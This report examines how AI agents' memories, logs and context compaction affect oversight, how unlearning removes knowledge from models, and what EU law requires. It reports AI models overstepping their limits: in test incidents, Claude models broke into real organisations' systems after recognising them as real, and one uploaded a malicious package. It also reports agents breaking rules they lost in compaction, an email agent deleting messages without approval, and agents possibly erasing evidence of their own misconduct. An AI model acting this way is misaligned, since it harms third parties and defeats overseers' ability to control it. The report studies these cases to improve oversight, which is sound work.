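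Where the log is kept also matters. Gruber and Hilgert studied OpenClaw by comparing copies of its computer's disk made before and after each action. The richest evidence was in the session transcripts, which hold the conversation, the model's reasoning and its tool calls. OpenClaw stores these in a hidden folder in the user's home directory. The user can delete them, and the agent might too if its owner lets it run commands without restrictions. *Agent Flight Recorder* proposes records that reveal tampering and can be checked by a neutral outsider without trusting the company involved. These would expose a missing or altered entry but wouldn't restore its contents.

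### A memory with a history

Claude Managed Agents, a service for developers who build agents on Anthropic's models, keeps much of the history that the payment investigator needs. It stores each agent's memories as text files. According to Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents*, developers can trace a memory to the agent and session that produced it.

Every change to a memory adds a version to its history, and these versions remain after the memory is deleted. Anthropic's *Memory Versions* explains that each version records whether the change created, modified or deleted the memory, and whether it came from a person, a program or an agent's session. When an agent makes the change, the version names the session but not the person who started it, so an investigator has to look that up separately.

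If the firm had used this service, the investigator could find the deleted note and the session that wrote it, then check whether the agent had read an email just before writing it. They could also see what the agent loaded on 10 April, because the session's events include its reads. A developer can undo a bad change by retrieving an old version and writing its text back into the memory, but this wouldn't recover the £8,200.

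However, Anthropic's *Using agent memory* says old versions are kept for 30 days. Recent versions stay longer, so a memory that seldom changes may keep more of its history, and developers can export versions to preserve them. The version from 3 March was 83 days old when the printer complained, so it might already have been deleted. Anyone with permission to delete the whole memory store can also remove every version at once.

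### The incidents of July 2026

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two days later, Anthropic began searching its old tests for similar incidents. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that it reviewed 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. By the next day it had identified three incidents, involving six runs, in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. It disclosed them on July 30.

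In each case, Claude was doing an exercise that required it to break into a fictional network and find a hidden piece of text. Anthropic had told Claude it had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, which supplied the test environment, had left the machines connected.

The transcripts showed what Claude did and some of its reasoning. In four runs, Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose website address matched the name of the fictional target. It took passwords and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. In all four runs it eventually recognised that the system was real, but carried on. In two, it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise.

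Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to PyPI, a public library of code, and 15 real computers ran it. The model had reasoned early on that doing this on the real internet would be "NOT okay", but it later concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers' clocks showed the year as 2026. In the third incident, an internal research model broke into a company's application but stopped when it worked out that the target was real.

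Anthropic might have discovered parts of this without the transcripts. Checking the network settings would have revealed the open connection, though not whether Claude had used it. Anthropic says a closer review of network logs could have helped, but those are stored records too. PyPI's security systems removed the package after about an hour, which left a trace outside the company. Neither of the two victim organisations that Anthropic had managed to contact had noticed the intrusion. Even if one had, it would have struggled to connect the attack to an AI test and couldn't have learned what the model believed at the time.

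The earliest incidents date from April and the review began on July 23, so the earliest transcripts were at least 12 weeks old by then. A 30-day retention limit would have deleted them. Keeping these transcripts was an easy choice, however, because the tests involved no customer data. The case supports long retention for a company's own dangerous experiments, but it is much less informative about how long the company should keep customers' conversations.

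This account of Anthropic's failure also comes from Anthropic itself. The company said it was discussing an outside review in which METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, would have access to all the transcripts. Such a review would be much weaker if Anthropic had deleted them. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) shows that the review was still being planned on August 31. Ten days later, Muncaster's *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident* (2026) reported that the company had found a fourth case.

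### Records that nobody reads

The July incidents also count against the argument from auditing. Anthropic had transcripts of the April break-ins for about three months but didn't discover the break-ins until a competitor's accident prompted it to look. Keeping the records did nothing for the victims during that time. A company that checks activity as it happens and then deletes the logs might protect people better than one that stores all its logs without reading them. Anthropic says real-time monitoring would have helped reveal the problem sooner.

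But a live monitor has to decide immediately, so it can only catch problems it can recognise at the time. Chan and colleagues think it works best for clear rules, such as spending limits or banned tools. Old logs let people look for problems they hadn't thought of before, and what they find can improve the monitor. For example, OpenAI's disclosure gave Anthropic a new reason to search the old runs.

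Another reply is that logs are better at showing what an agent did than why. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) notes that agents can produce detailed records automatically, so they are in some respects easier to follow than human workers, but they remain black boxes. The transcripts of the July incidents were unusually informative because the models wrote out their doubts, but a model can also act without writing down its real reason. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha et al., 2026), a survey of the field, mentions the unpredictability of models' decisions as a basic limit on reconstructing events.

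As with the lunch order, even a complete log of the payment might not explain the agent's choice. The investigator could learn more by rerunning the task many times, with and without the note. If the agent nearly always pays the right account without the note and often pays the wrong one with it, the note is the likely cause. This test requires the exact text the agent read, so the difficulty of explaining a model's behaviour is a reason to keep more of its inputs.

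### When an agent forgets its limits

Forgetting can also cause the misconduct that overseers want to prevent. An agent may obey a rule for hours, lose it during compaction and then break it. Du gave the hypothetical example of an agent that forgets that it must not call the production database, and researchers measured the effect in 2026.

Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, gave agents rules such as "never send email outside the company", followed by a long stretch of ordinary work and then a request that would break the rule. Chen compared the same agent with its full history and with a summary:

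Δ = v(M, [C(H); r]) − v(M, [H; r])

Here H is the history that includes the rule, C(H) is its compacted version, and r is the forbidden request. The function v is the probability that the model M breaks the rule, so Δ is the increase in that probability caused by compaction.

Across seven models and nine rules, the agents never broke a rule while they had their full history. After a single compaction, they broke it 30% of the time on average, and two models did so 59% of the time. In 81 compacted runs, agents never broke a rule that the summary had kept, but broke 40% of those it had lost. One model broke the rule in 60% of runs when Chen deleted it from the summary and in none when Chen put it back, so the length of the conversation can't explain the failures.

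Rules that an organisation had set for itself, such as a spending limit, were the most vulnerable. Compaction raised violations of these by 50 percentage points, compared with 6 points for general safety rules such as not revealing someone's social security number. Compaction doesn't change the safety training in a model's weights, but that training doesn't include a particular firm's rule that a manager must approve purchases over $100.

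Chen's summaries were very short, so the headline figure is somewhat pessimistic. When Chen allowed 300 words, 88% of the rules survived and the violation rate was 7%, compared with 23% survival and a 28% violation rate at 15 words. But a long job may involve several compactions, and the violation rate reached 78% after four. *The Compaction Cliff in Long-Running AI Agent Memory* (2026) found the same decline over repeated rounds in every family of models it tested.

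Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, tested a wider range of instructions, including style preferences. They inserted these into conversations of around 100,000 tokens or more, and the summarising methods kept only 17% on average. The methods did a little better with 126 instructions that people had given to coding agents, but none kept more than 28.6%. Far more instructions survived in shorter conversations, including about 90% in one set of 10,000-token histories. Repeating an instruction, calling it important or giving it shortly before the compaction also helped.

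### The deleted emails

The best-known case of a lost instruction involves Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs. In February 2026 she connected OpenClaw to her email and asked it to suggest what to delete or archive. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes her as telling it "don't action until I tell you to". This setup had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and she said the agent lost the instruction in the process.

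Reports differ on how much the agent deleted. The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*, which is based on Yue's posts, says that the agent began deleting and archiving hundreds of emails. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* says only that it "attempted to delete emails" despite repeated commands to stop. According to Fortune (2026), the researcher Kate Crawford told an audience at Mobile World Congress in March that the agent had deleted Yue's "entire inbox", which is probably an exaggeration.

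The cause is also less certain than most retellings suggest. Yue had earlier deleted the instructions to "be proactive" that she could find in the agent's files, but she wrote that she might have missed one and hadn't worked that part out. A leftover instruction could have contributed, along with the loss of the instruction to wait. A version history of the files would show whether any such instruction remained, and the session transcript might show what the summary had kept.

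Wang and colleagues tested whether Yue's explanation was plausible by giving an agent a similar inbox and the same kind of instruction. In 100 sessions, the agent never deleted an email before compaction. Afterwards, when it received a message such as "continue", it deleted emails without approval in 30 sessions. The summary had lost the instruction in 75 sessions, and the agent deleted emails without approval in 28 of those (37%), compared with 2 of the 25 (8%) where the instruction survived. This makes Yue's account believable, although it can't establish what happened in her inbox.

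Even when the researchers repeated the instruction in the first message after compaction, the agent still deleted emails in 13 sessions. In one session, the summary had dropped the instruction and also changed the task from suggesting deletions to carrying them out. Repeating the instruction does not correct a change like that.

### Keeping rules out of the summary

Defenders of compaction can reply that all this is bad engineering and easy to fix. Developers can put standing instructions where the summarising software doesn't change them. In Chen's tests, compaction caused no extra violations when the rule was in the system message, a block of the developer's instructions that many programs preserve. Violations rose by 50 points when the same rule came from a user's message and by 45 when it came from stored memory.

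Chen's remedy is to copy each rule into a protected list, which the software adds back word for word after every compaction. The list reduced violations to zero in all seven models and took up only about 47 tokens. In a separate test, the agents completed 99% of the permitted actions, so the list didn't make them overcautious.

But the software has to recognise a rule before it can protect it. Wang and colleagues used a small model to pick out instructions from the user's messages and keep them in a separate list, and it caught 90% to 95% of them. With that list, agents chose the obedient option on two-option questions 93% to 96% of the time, up from about 54%. A developer who protects 95% of prohibitions still risks losing the rest, particularly if a user only hinted at what they wanted. Agents may also break a rule they can see. When Chen inserted a fake notice that the protected rules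 had been replaced, agents broke them in 17% of runs.

For the most dangerous actions, a developer can avoid relying on the model's memory. According to Gruber and Hilgert, OpenClaw has a mechanism that can hold risky commands until a person approves them. If it had covered the delete command in Yue's email, the agent could have forgotten her instruction without harming anything. Such a mechanism works well for simple prohibitions but poorly for instructions like "be tactful with this client", which ordinary software can't check.

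These remedies address much of the worry about lost instructions without requiring anyone to keep whole conversations. A protected list also shows investigators which rules applied when the agent acted, but not what the agent had read or why the payment went wrong.

### Who may delete

Erasing a memory may also erase evidence. Sometimes that harms the user, as when the office manager, while tidying up, deletes the note that would have exposed a fraudster. It can also harm someone else. The manager might delete the note to hide a mistake, a company might choose a short retention window so that a court finds less, and an agent might remove traces of its own misconduct. DeChant's ban on agents editing their memories addresses only the last case.

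Anthropic's versioned memory offers a compromise called redaction, which removes the content of an old version but keeps the record of who changed the memory and when. Anthropic recommends it for leaked passwords, personal information and users' deletion requests. In the payment case, an investigator could still see that an agent's session created a note on 3 March and that a particular user deleted it on 12 April. The investigator would know whom to question but would have to get the account number from the bank.

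Redaction also removes the version's hash, a short code computed from the text. If the hash remained, an investigator could use it to check whether a copy of the note from someone's laptop was genuine. But someone trying to recover the deleted text could also test guesses against the hash until one matched, which is practical for something as short as an account number. Anthropic's choice to remove the hash protects privacy but somewhat weakens the evidence.

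Another approach is to keep the evidence but restrict access to it. Chan and colleagues suggest that people who want identifiable records could have to show a compelling need, get an independent adjudicator's approval, or both. They also suggest that users' representatives could help decide how the data is used. The agent could then stop using a memory immediately while a sealed copy stayed available for disputes, although that copy could still be stolen or subpoenaed.

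The user's claim to deletion is strongest when the information is about them and the agent has never acted on it. If the woman with the allergy deletes that fact before ordering anything, nobody else needs the record. The note about the printer's account is different because it affected someone who had no say in its deletion. A firm could reasonably be required to keep a restricted copy until the payment can no longer be disputed.

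To apply such a rule, the software would have to record which memories each action relied on. Researchers have paid less attention to this side of memory. *Always-On Agents* reviewed 435 works and found that they focused more on storing and retrieving information than on governing or discarding it.

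## Whether knowledge can be removed from a trained model

All sides of this debate assume that people can make an AI system forget. For stored memory and records, the main difficulty is finding every copy. Removing knowledge from a model's weights is harder because they contain no separate copy to find.

Zenglin Shi, who leads an unlearning team at Hefei University of Technology, explains in a China Science Daily article that a model is not a database (王, 2026, *删了聊天记录，大模型就真的忘了吗？*). If training teaches it to connect a person with their birthday, Shi says, that connection becomes part of the weights, and deleting the chat doesn't remove it.

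### Why a fact has no single location

During training, a model repeatedly predicts the next piece of a text, and the software adjusts the model's weights to make the right answer more likely. Each text slightly changes a huge number of weights, and each weight reflects a huge number of texts. So a developer can't delete a person's birthday by setting one weight to zero, and changing every weight involved would alter other things the model has learned.

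*Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Barez, Fu and colleagues, 2025) describes removing the effect of particular training examples as relatively straightforward. General knowledge is harder to remove because it comes from many examples, and abilities are hardest because they arise from combinations of knowledge. For example, a model that has lost a method for breaking into computers might rebuild it from basic programming concepts.

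The only exact method is to train a new model from scratch on everything except the deleted data, so that the data has no influence on the new weights. Researchers call such a model the oracle and compare other methods with it, but *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap* (Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh, 2026) describes it as impractical. A company would have to repeat its whole training run whenever someone asked for a deletion. It would also have to keep all the other training data, which may include other people's personal information.

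One early shortcut, which Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe in *Agentic Unlearning*, was to divide the training data into separate parts so that deleting data required retraining only on the affected part. This works only if the developer planned for it before training.

Even exact removal can leave the fact in the model. If the woman with the peanut allergy also mentioned her allergy on a public blog, retraining without her chats would not remove what the model learned from the blog.

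### Unlearning step by step

Approximate unlearning trains the finished model a little more. Suppose the woman's chats went into a model's training data. The developer collects a forget set, such as questions whose answers reveal her allergy, and a retain set of material the model should still handle, such as general questions about allergies. The developer then trains the model on both sets at once, with an objective that rewards different behaviour on each.

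*Agentic Unlearning* uses this objective, which training tries to make as small as possible:

L(θ) = L_CE(D_R) + λT² · L_KL(D_F)

θ stands for the weights, D_R for the retain set and D_F for the forget set. L_CE is large when the model gives little probability to the right answers on the retain set, so reducing it preserves what the model should know. L_KL measures how far the model's answers on the forget set are from those of an untrained network with random weights. Reducing it makes "peanuts" little more likely than any other word when someone asks about the woman. λ sets how much forgetting counts relative to retention. The temperature T flattens the probabilities before the comparison so that unlikely words also matter, and T² offsets the weaker training signal that results.

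In tests on medical exam questions, the model still answered 86% of the forget set correctly when λ was below 0.5. Raising λ to 3.0 or more cut this to 64%, but accuracy on other exam questions fell to 66%. The best setting was 1.5, which gave 68% on the forget set and 90% on the other questions.

Other methods mostly change the forgetting term. The simplest, gradient ascent, reverses ordinary training by maximising

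−E[log M(y | x)]

over the forget set, where M(y | x) is the probability that the model gives to the original answer y after the question x. This can always grow larger, so training may go on damaging the model long after it has stopped giving the answer. Representation misdirection, or RMU, pushes the model's internal activity towards random noise when it reads about the unwanted subject. Another approach trains a copy of the model to know the unwanted material better, then subtracts the resulting change in weights from the original.

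A developer can also train the model to say "I don't know". Shi's team does this, but first discards the changes to the weights that conflict most with what the model should keep.

A badly damaged model can appear to have forgotten information successfully. Shi's team applied an existing unlearning method to a model that reads images, then asked it which city a person lived in. The model repeated a single word, and it gave the same word when asked for the colour of the person's hair, which was visible in the photo. It would have scored very well on a test that only counted leaked secrets.

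The damage also accumulates. People send deletion requests at different times, and Barez and colleagues point out that each round of unlearning begins with a model that earlier rounds have weakened. Processing requests in batches would reduce the number of rounds, but people would have to wait longer.

### How quickly the knowledge returns

Most unlearning seems to make knowledge harder to reach without destroying it. The clearest evidence comes from a test in which researchers made a model unlearn a set of facts, none of which could be guessed from the others, and then retrained it on some of them. The model recovered about 88% of its earlier accuracy on the facts it wasn't retrained on, so those facts must still have been in its weights. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) cites this result as evidence that current methods don't truly remove knowledge.

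The same paper notes that further training on harmless, unrelated tasks can undo unlearning by accident. For example, a hospital that downloads an unlearned model and adapts it to write appointment letters might restore information that the developer thought was gone.

One explanation is that unlearning leaves the weights in a position where small changes can reverse it. According to *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), this happens with NPO, a common method that trains the model to avoid the original answers. Developers can guard against this by training the model so that the knowledge stays removed even under the most damaging small changes they can find, though this takes more computing.

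*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) describes a more thorough method. The developer applies a standard unlearning method to a model, makes a copy, damages the copy's weights with random noise, and trains the copy to imitate the first model's outputs. Since those outputs no longer show the unwanted knowledge, the copy is unlikely to relearn it. More noise gives more protection but requires more training to repair the copy, so the method is a compromise between quick unlearning and full retraining.

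These attacks require changing the model's weights. Anyone can do that with an open-weight model, whose weights the developer publishes. If the weights are private, outsiders can change them only through a customisation service, if the company offers one.

### Keeping knowledge out from the start

A developer who knows in advance what a model shouldn't learn can remove it from the training data. This isn't strictly forgetting, because the model never had the knowledge.

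O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, filtered training data to remove biology that might help someone build a biological weapon. They trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on about 550 billion tokens. The strictest filter removed every document containing at least two terms from a blocklist, about 8% of the main training data. A gentler version used a second model to keep flagged documents that were harmless in the last phase of training. Filtering increased the computation needed by less than 1%.

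The filtered models did poorly on questions about the unwanted biology and showed no loss of unrelated ability. The researchers then tried to teach them the missing material with 10,000 steps of training on about 300 million tokens. The models resisted this more than ten times as well as models with safeguards added after training. Training on ordinary Wikipedia text didn't restore the knowledge, though it quickly undid circuit breaking, a safeguard that scrambles a model's internal activity when it processes harmful text.

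Removing whole documents from training data also discards harmless text. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed only the unwanted words and passages, using medicine as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion weights, was about as good at predicting medical text as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing. When whole documents were removed instead, the fraction was about one-thirtieth. The filtered models scored around chance on two medical exams, with no noticeable loss in other subjects.

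Filters make mistakes, though. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) cites a classifier that caught 98% of hazardous biology documents, but more than half of what it flagged was harmless. The paper proposes reserving a small group of weights for the unwanted subject. During training, documents labelled as belonging to that subject can change only the reserved weights, which the developer sets to zero at the end. Hazardous documents that the filter missed also tend to change mostly the reserved weights.

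Researchers tested this on a small model trained on Wikipedia, with biology as the unwanted subject. Relearning biology took 92 million tokens, compared with 13 million after RMU. Strict filtering made relearning equally slow, but it also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and the earth sciences. Reserving weights required about 6% more computing to reach the same level of general knowledge.

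### The three measures together

The newest comparison combines filtering with unlearning. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered medical documents out of the training data. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step that made the model worse at predicting some of those documents. The table shows the results for models with about a billion weights. The middle columns show how much harder it was for each model to produce the right answers than for a model trained on all the data.

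| Method | Loss in medicine (the target) | Loss in biology (closely related) | Loss in other subjects | Medical tokens needed to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering documents | 1.27 | 0.44 | 0.03 | 0.10 million |
| Filtering tokens | 3.04 | 1.01 | 0.12 | 0.23 million |
| Filtering documents, then RMU | 4.69 | 1.13 | 0.16 | 0.15 million |
| Filtering documents, with suppression during training | 4.09 | 0.59 | 0.16 | 2.09 million |

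RMU appeared to remove the most medical knowledge, but its effect disappeared almost as quickly as the effect of filtering alone. A developer who tested the models only before release would have wrongly chosen the RMU model. Suppression during training took about 20 times as much effort to undo as filtering alone, and it did less damage to the model's knowledge of biology than RMU. The advantage of suppression also grew with model size, although nobody has shown that it keeps growing in models as large as today's leading ones.

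Even in the best result, the 2.09 million tokens needed to undo the filtering are only about 0.01% of the original training. Glarou and Jaggi trained each model on about 20 tokens per weight, or roughly 20 billion in all. But "undo" here means only that the model predicts medical papers as well as the unfiltered one does. A model might manage this partly by picking up the style of such papers, before it can answer medical questions.

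The token counts also can't be compared across studies, because the studies used different subjects, model sizes and definitions of success. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* withstood hundreds of millions of tokens, while those in *DETER* gave way after a hundred thousand.

*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) argues on theoretical grounds that removing every harmful example from the training data leaves no information about those examples in the weights, but doesn't determine how fast the model would learn them later. In one experiment, rescaling some of a filtered model's weights taught it nothing, but it then learned the excluded material about as fast as an unfiltered model.

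### Facts the model can work out

Even if unlearning completely removes a fact from a model's weights, the model may still be able to infer it from other facts. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from the Harry Potter novels. A model that has forgotten that Ron and Ginny Weasley are siblings may still know that both are children of Arthur and Molly.

To prevent this, the developer has to break every chain of reasoning that leads to the fact. The paper defines the strength of a chain P as

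C(P) = min u(t), over every fact t in P

where u(t) is the model's confidence in fact t. A chain is only as strong as its weakest fact, so weakening one is enough. But forgetting that Arthur is Ginny's father leaves the chain through Molly. The developer must also remove one of Molly's links to the children. The researchers' software searches for these chains and chooses the set of facts that breaks them all at the lowest cost, treating facts the model holds confidently as more expensive to lose.

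Removing related facts along with the target produced substantially deeper forgetting than removing the target alone, but it also deletes true facts that nobody had complained about. The search for related facts can also miss chains of facts that lead back to the target. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2025) found that even related facts in which a model has low confidence can substantially weaken unlearning. The *MemCut* experiments showed that models can infer personal facts in the same way. For example, a model that has forgotten a man's age may still be able to estimate it from the year he left school.

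### Facts the model can read again

A model can also use information in its context. O'Brien and colleagues gave their filtered models biology questions with a passage containing the answer, and the models did well. An agent that can search the web could find such passages by itself. Circuit breaking prevented the models from using the passages, but no defence worked when the researchers combined further training with a supplied passage.

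Removed knowledge can also return through stored memory, a problem that *Agentic Unlearning* calls backflow. Suppose a developer removes the woman's allergy from the weights but leaves a note about it in stored memory. The agent reads the note, mentions the allergy in an answer, and saves a new note about the conversation. If the developer later trains on that conversation, the allergy returns to the weights. Deleting only the note can fail too, because the model may still mention the allergy from its weights, and the software may save it again.

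The paper's remedy is to clear stored memory before changing the weights. The software keeps a map of which summaries and other entries came from which original memories. It blocks the chosen memories from search, deletes them, and removes any entries derived only from them. Entries that also have other sources stay, but the software must update them because they could still contain the deleted detail. The developer then trains the weights with the objective given earlier.

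The researchers tested this on a medical model with eight billion weights and a store of 2,000 memories. These are the results for 100 forgotten exam questions.

| Accuracy | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Model on the forgotten questions | 89.3% | 73.0% |
| Model on new questions from the same exams | 91.0% | 92.5% |
| Model on other sets of medical questions | 87.3% | 90.5% |
| Stored memory on the forgotten questions | 78% | 14% |
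| Stored memory on the questions to keep | 54% | 56% |

The stored memory lost most of the targeted information without affecting the rest. Accuracy on the forgotten questions fell to 74.3% when the researchers changed only the weights and to 85.7% when they changed only the memory. Changing both mattered more for a test that uses the model's behaviour to infer whether a question was in its training data. The test's score fell from 0.637 to 0.552, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

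Accuracy on the forgotten questions dropped to 73%, but a model that had never seen them would probably have scored about 90%, since the original model answered 91% of new questions correctly. The method therefore seems to have made the model unusually bad at these questions rather than returning it to the state it would have been in without them. Exam questions are also a poor test of whether a model has forgotten private facts, because a good medical model can work out the answers without having seen the questions. The main experiments don't check whether further training brings the knowledge back.

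### Silence as evidence

A model that answers "I don't know" when asked about a deleted fact may only have learned to refuse, as Shi notes of his own method. In *Can LLMs Truly Forget?*, Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026) taught a small model about invented authors and then tried to make it unlearn some of them. Several methods succeeded by the standard measures. But when another model rephrased the questions, set up role-play or used false claims of authority, the unlearned models revealed the information nearly as often as a model that had unlearned nothing. The scoring was imperfect, since people agreed with the automatic judge in only seven of the ten cases they checked.

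Researchers can also look for remaining knowledge inside the model. *Suppression is not Deletion* describes tests on coding models that had supposedly unlearned outdated programming functions. Simple classifiers trained on the models' internal activity could still tell the outdated functions from the current ones.

Tests can also wrongly suggest that a model has kept a fact. Some attacks feed a model numerical inputs that correspond to no real words and adjust them until it produces a chosen answer. *Soft Token Attacks Cannot Reliably Audit Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) found that these attacks can make a model produce any information, so their success doesn't show that the model had kept the fact. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) therefore recommends tests that give the model as little new information as possible. The experiment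 with the 88% recovery rate is convincing partly because the extra training never included the facts the model recovered.

### What a company must keep to prove deletion

Users can't run most of these tests on a company's private model, so the company would have to supply the evidence. Tiwary and colleagues propose a measure that compares the model before and after unlearning:

G = average of [log p₀(yₜ) − log pᵤ(yₜ)]

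For each token yₜ of an answer, p₀ is the probability that the original model gives it, and pᵤ is the probability that the unlearned model does. G measures how much less likely the answer became after unlearning. If G is large for the information the company meant to delete and close to zero for everything else, the company has evidence that it changed what it intended to change. This doesn't rule out suppression, because the model could still hold the answer while being less likely to give it.

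The calculation also requires the original model and the deleted text. To show that it had removed the information about the woman's allergy, the company would have to keep both a model that still contained it and a record of what she wanted removed. The company could let an independent auditor run the test and then destroy both, but nobody could repeat the test afterwards. The system in *Agentic Unlearning* also keeps a list of the identifiers of deleted memories and a log of each deletion. These records hold less than the memories themselves, but they still show that something was deleted.

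Unlearning can leave such a trace in the model's behaviour too. If a model answers oddly only when asked about a particular person, a stranger may guess that this person requested a deletion. Tiwary and colleagues tested eleven methods and found that none met all four of their criteria: removing the target, preserving other knowledge, hiding the deletion from outsiders and giving the company evidence of it.

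The researchers' own solution improved the scores, but it should worry the user because it leaves the data in the model. The original model drafts each answer, and the software rejects any draft that seems to contain deleted information. To outsiders, the system behaves much as if it had forgotten, but the company still runs the model that holds the data. Anyone who stole that model's weights would have the data too.

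A dishonest company could do something similar without telling anyone. *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning* (2026) points out that the provider under audit supplies the answers an auditor sees, so the answers may look right even if the model hasn't changed. The paper proposes examining the model's internal activity as well, but ordinary updates also change that activity, so an auditor has to separate the effect of the deletion from other changes. According to the paper, no existing check is both accurate and widely applicable.

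### Personal facts and whole subjects

Barez and colleagues consider privacy the most promising use of unlearning because it concerns specific data rather than broad abilities. I think suppression gives real but limited protection when a company runs the model on its own computers.

Someone who asks an ordinary question probably won't get the information the model was trained to forget, though a determined attacker might. The protection is much weaker for an open-weight model, since anyone can retrain it and the developer can't recall downloaded copies.

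Keeping personal chats out of the training data is therefore safer than trying to remove them later. A filter can't predict which messages someone will regret, so the company would have to leave out whole categories, such as anything about health, or use only chats that people had agreed to share. For chats already in a model, the company could suppress the information at once and leave the chats out when it next trains a model from scratch. Removal would eventually be exact, but only if the company retired the old model. Barez and colleagues note that the law treats deletion as either done or not done, while unlearning achieves it by degrees.

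The usefulness argument is strongest against removing whole subjects. In the *DETER* experiments, every method that removed medical knowledge also removed some knowledge of biology. Barez and colleagues warn that a model without detailed knowledge of security flaws might fail to recognise and avoid them. O'Brien and colleagues suggest a partial solution for models whose weights stay private. The provider could leave a dangerous subject out of the weights and give trusted users a version that can look it up in a database. This would work better for finding facts than for tasks that need long familiarity with a subject, such as diagnosing a patient.

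Removing one person's details from a model's weights barely makes the model less useful. An assistant ordering lunch for a woman with an allergy can read about the allergy in her own stored memory, so it doesn't need that information in weights shared by millions of users.

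## Where the law requires deletion and where it requires records

The GDPR, which has applied in the EU since 2018, limits what personal data a company may hold and for how long. But the AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, will require a company to keep logs if its AI system does certain high-stakes work. American courts can also stop a company from deleting data once a dispute begins. In 2025, a judge ordered OpenAI to keep chats that its users had deleted.

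### What the GDPR requires companies to delete

Article 5 of the GDPR contains two principles that limit memory. Under data minimisation, personal data must be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for a stated purpose. Under storage limitation, a company may keep data in a form that identifies people "for no longer than is necessary" for that purpose. The GDPR doesn't specify a number of days, so each company has to decide how long to keep data for each purpose and be ready to defend its choice.

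These principles are hard to apply to an agent's stored memory, because one note can serve many purposes. In New America's example, an assistant recommends insurance based on an old search for a physical therapist. The company then has to decide whether recommending insurance falls within the purpose for which the assistant saved the note. If the stated purpose is as broad as "helping the user", almost any note stays relevant forever and the limit restricts very little.

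Article 17 gives people a right to erasure. The Agencia Tributaria's *Right of deletion*, a notice from Spain's tax authority, sets out the grounds for a request. A company must erase data without undue delay if, for example, it no longer needs them for the original purpose, or if the person withdraws consent and the company has no other legal basis for using the data.

The Irish Data Protection Commission's *The right to erasure (Articles 17 & 19 of the GDPR)* lists the exceptions to this right. A company may refuse to delete data it needs to comply with a legal obligation or to bring or defend a legal claim. Other exceptions protect free expression, public health, and archiving or research. Each exception covers only the data necessary for its purpose. An employer that needs one page of a file to defend a lawsuit can't use the exception to keep the rest.

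The GDPR also requires some records. Under Article 5(2), a company must "be able to demonstrate" that it follows the regulation's data protection principles. If a regulator asks whether the company carried out an erasure request, the company needs evidence, such as the date of the request and a log showing that the deletion ran. This record can be very short, but the company can't delete every trace of the request.

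### What the AI Act requires companies to keep

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people notice when a system has become dangerous or has changed substantially. They must also help the provider (the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name) monitor it after sale, and help the deployer (the organisation that uses it) monitor it in use.

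Providers and deployers both have to keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs* reproduces the rule for providers, and the European Commission's *Article 26* reproduces the one for deployers. The printer complained about the misdirected payment after 83 days, so logs kept for six months would still have been available to investigate it.

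But the Act wouldn't have applied to that payment. Its high-risk category covers AI in products such as medical devices, and listed uses such as hiring, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. An agent that pays invoices or orders lunch is in neither group. So for most personal assistants, European law limits what the company may keep but doesn't require it to keep logs for investigators.

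Article 12 is also vague about what a log must contain. It gives a minimum list only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a street camera against a police database. Those logs must show when each use started and ended, which database the system searched, the input that produced a match, and who checked the result. For a hiring system, the provider has to work out which events matter.

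*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* (2026) argues that the usual technical logs are not enough where people and AI work together, because many serious failures come from confusion over who was responsible or from a person who didn't really supervise. In hiring, a technical log might show that the software gave an applicant a low score and that a recruiter rejected her a minute later, but not whether the recruiter had read her application. Recording that would require tracking the recruiter closely, so better oversight of the AI would mean more surveillance of an employee.

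None of these logging duties has started yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026. According to the National Law Review, it moved the start date for the listed uses, including hiring, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI built into regulated products, the date is now 2 August 2028.

### Two laws that give way to each other

The AI Act defers to data protection law in two places. The six-month minimum applies unless other law provides otherwise, "in particular in Union law on the protection of personal data". As amended, Article 2(7) also sets a general rule that, with two exceptions, "this Regulation shall not affect Regulation (EU) 2016/679", the GDPR (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

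The GDPR, however, does not require a company to erase data that it has a legal obligation to keep. Together, the two laws seem circular. The employer must keep the log unless the GDPR requires deletion, and the GDPR requires deletion unless another law requires the employer to keep the log.

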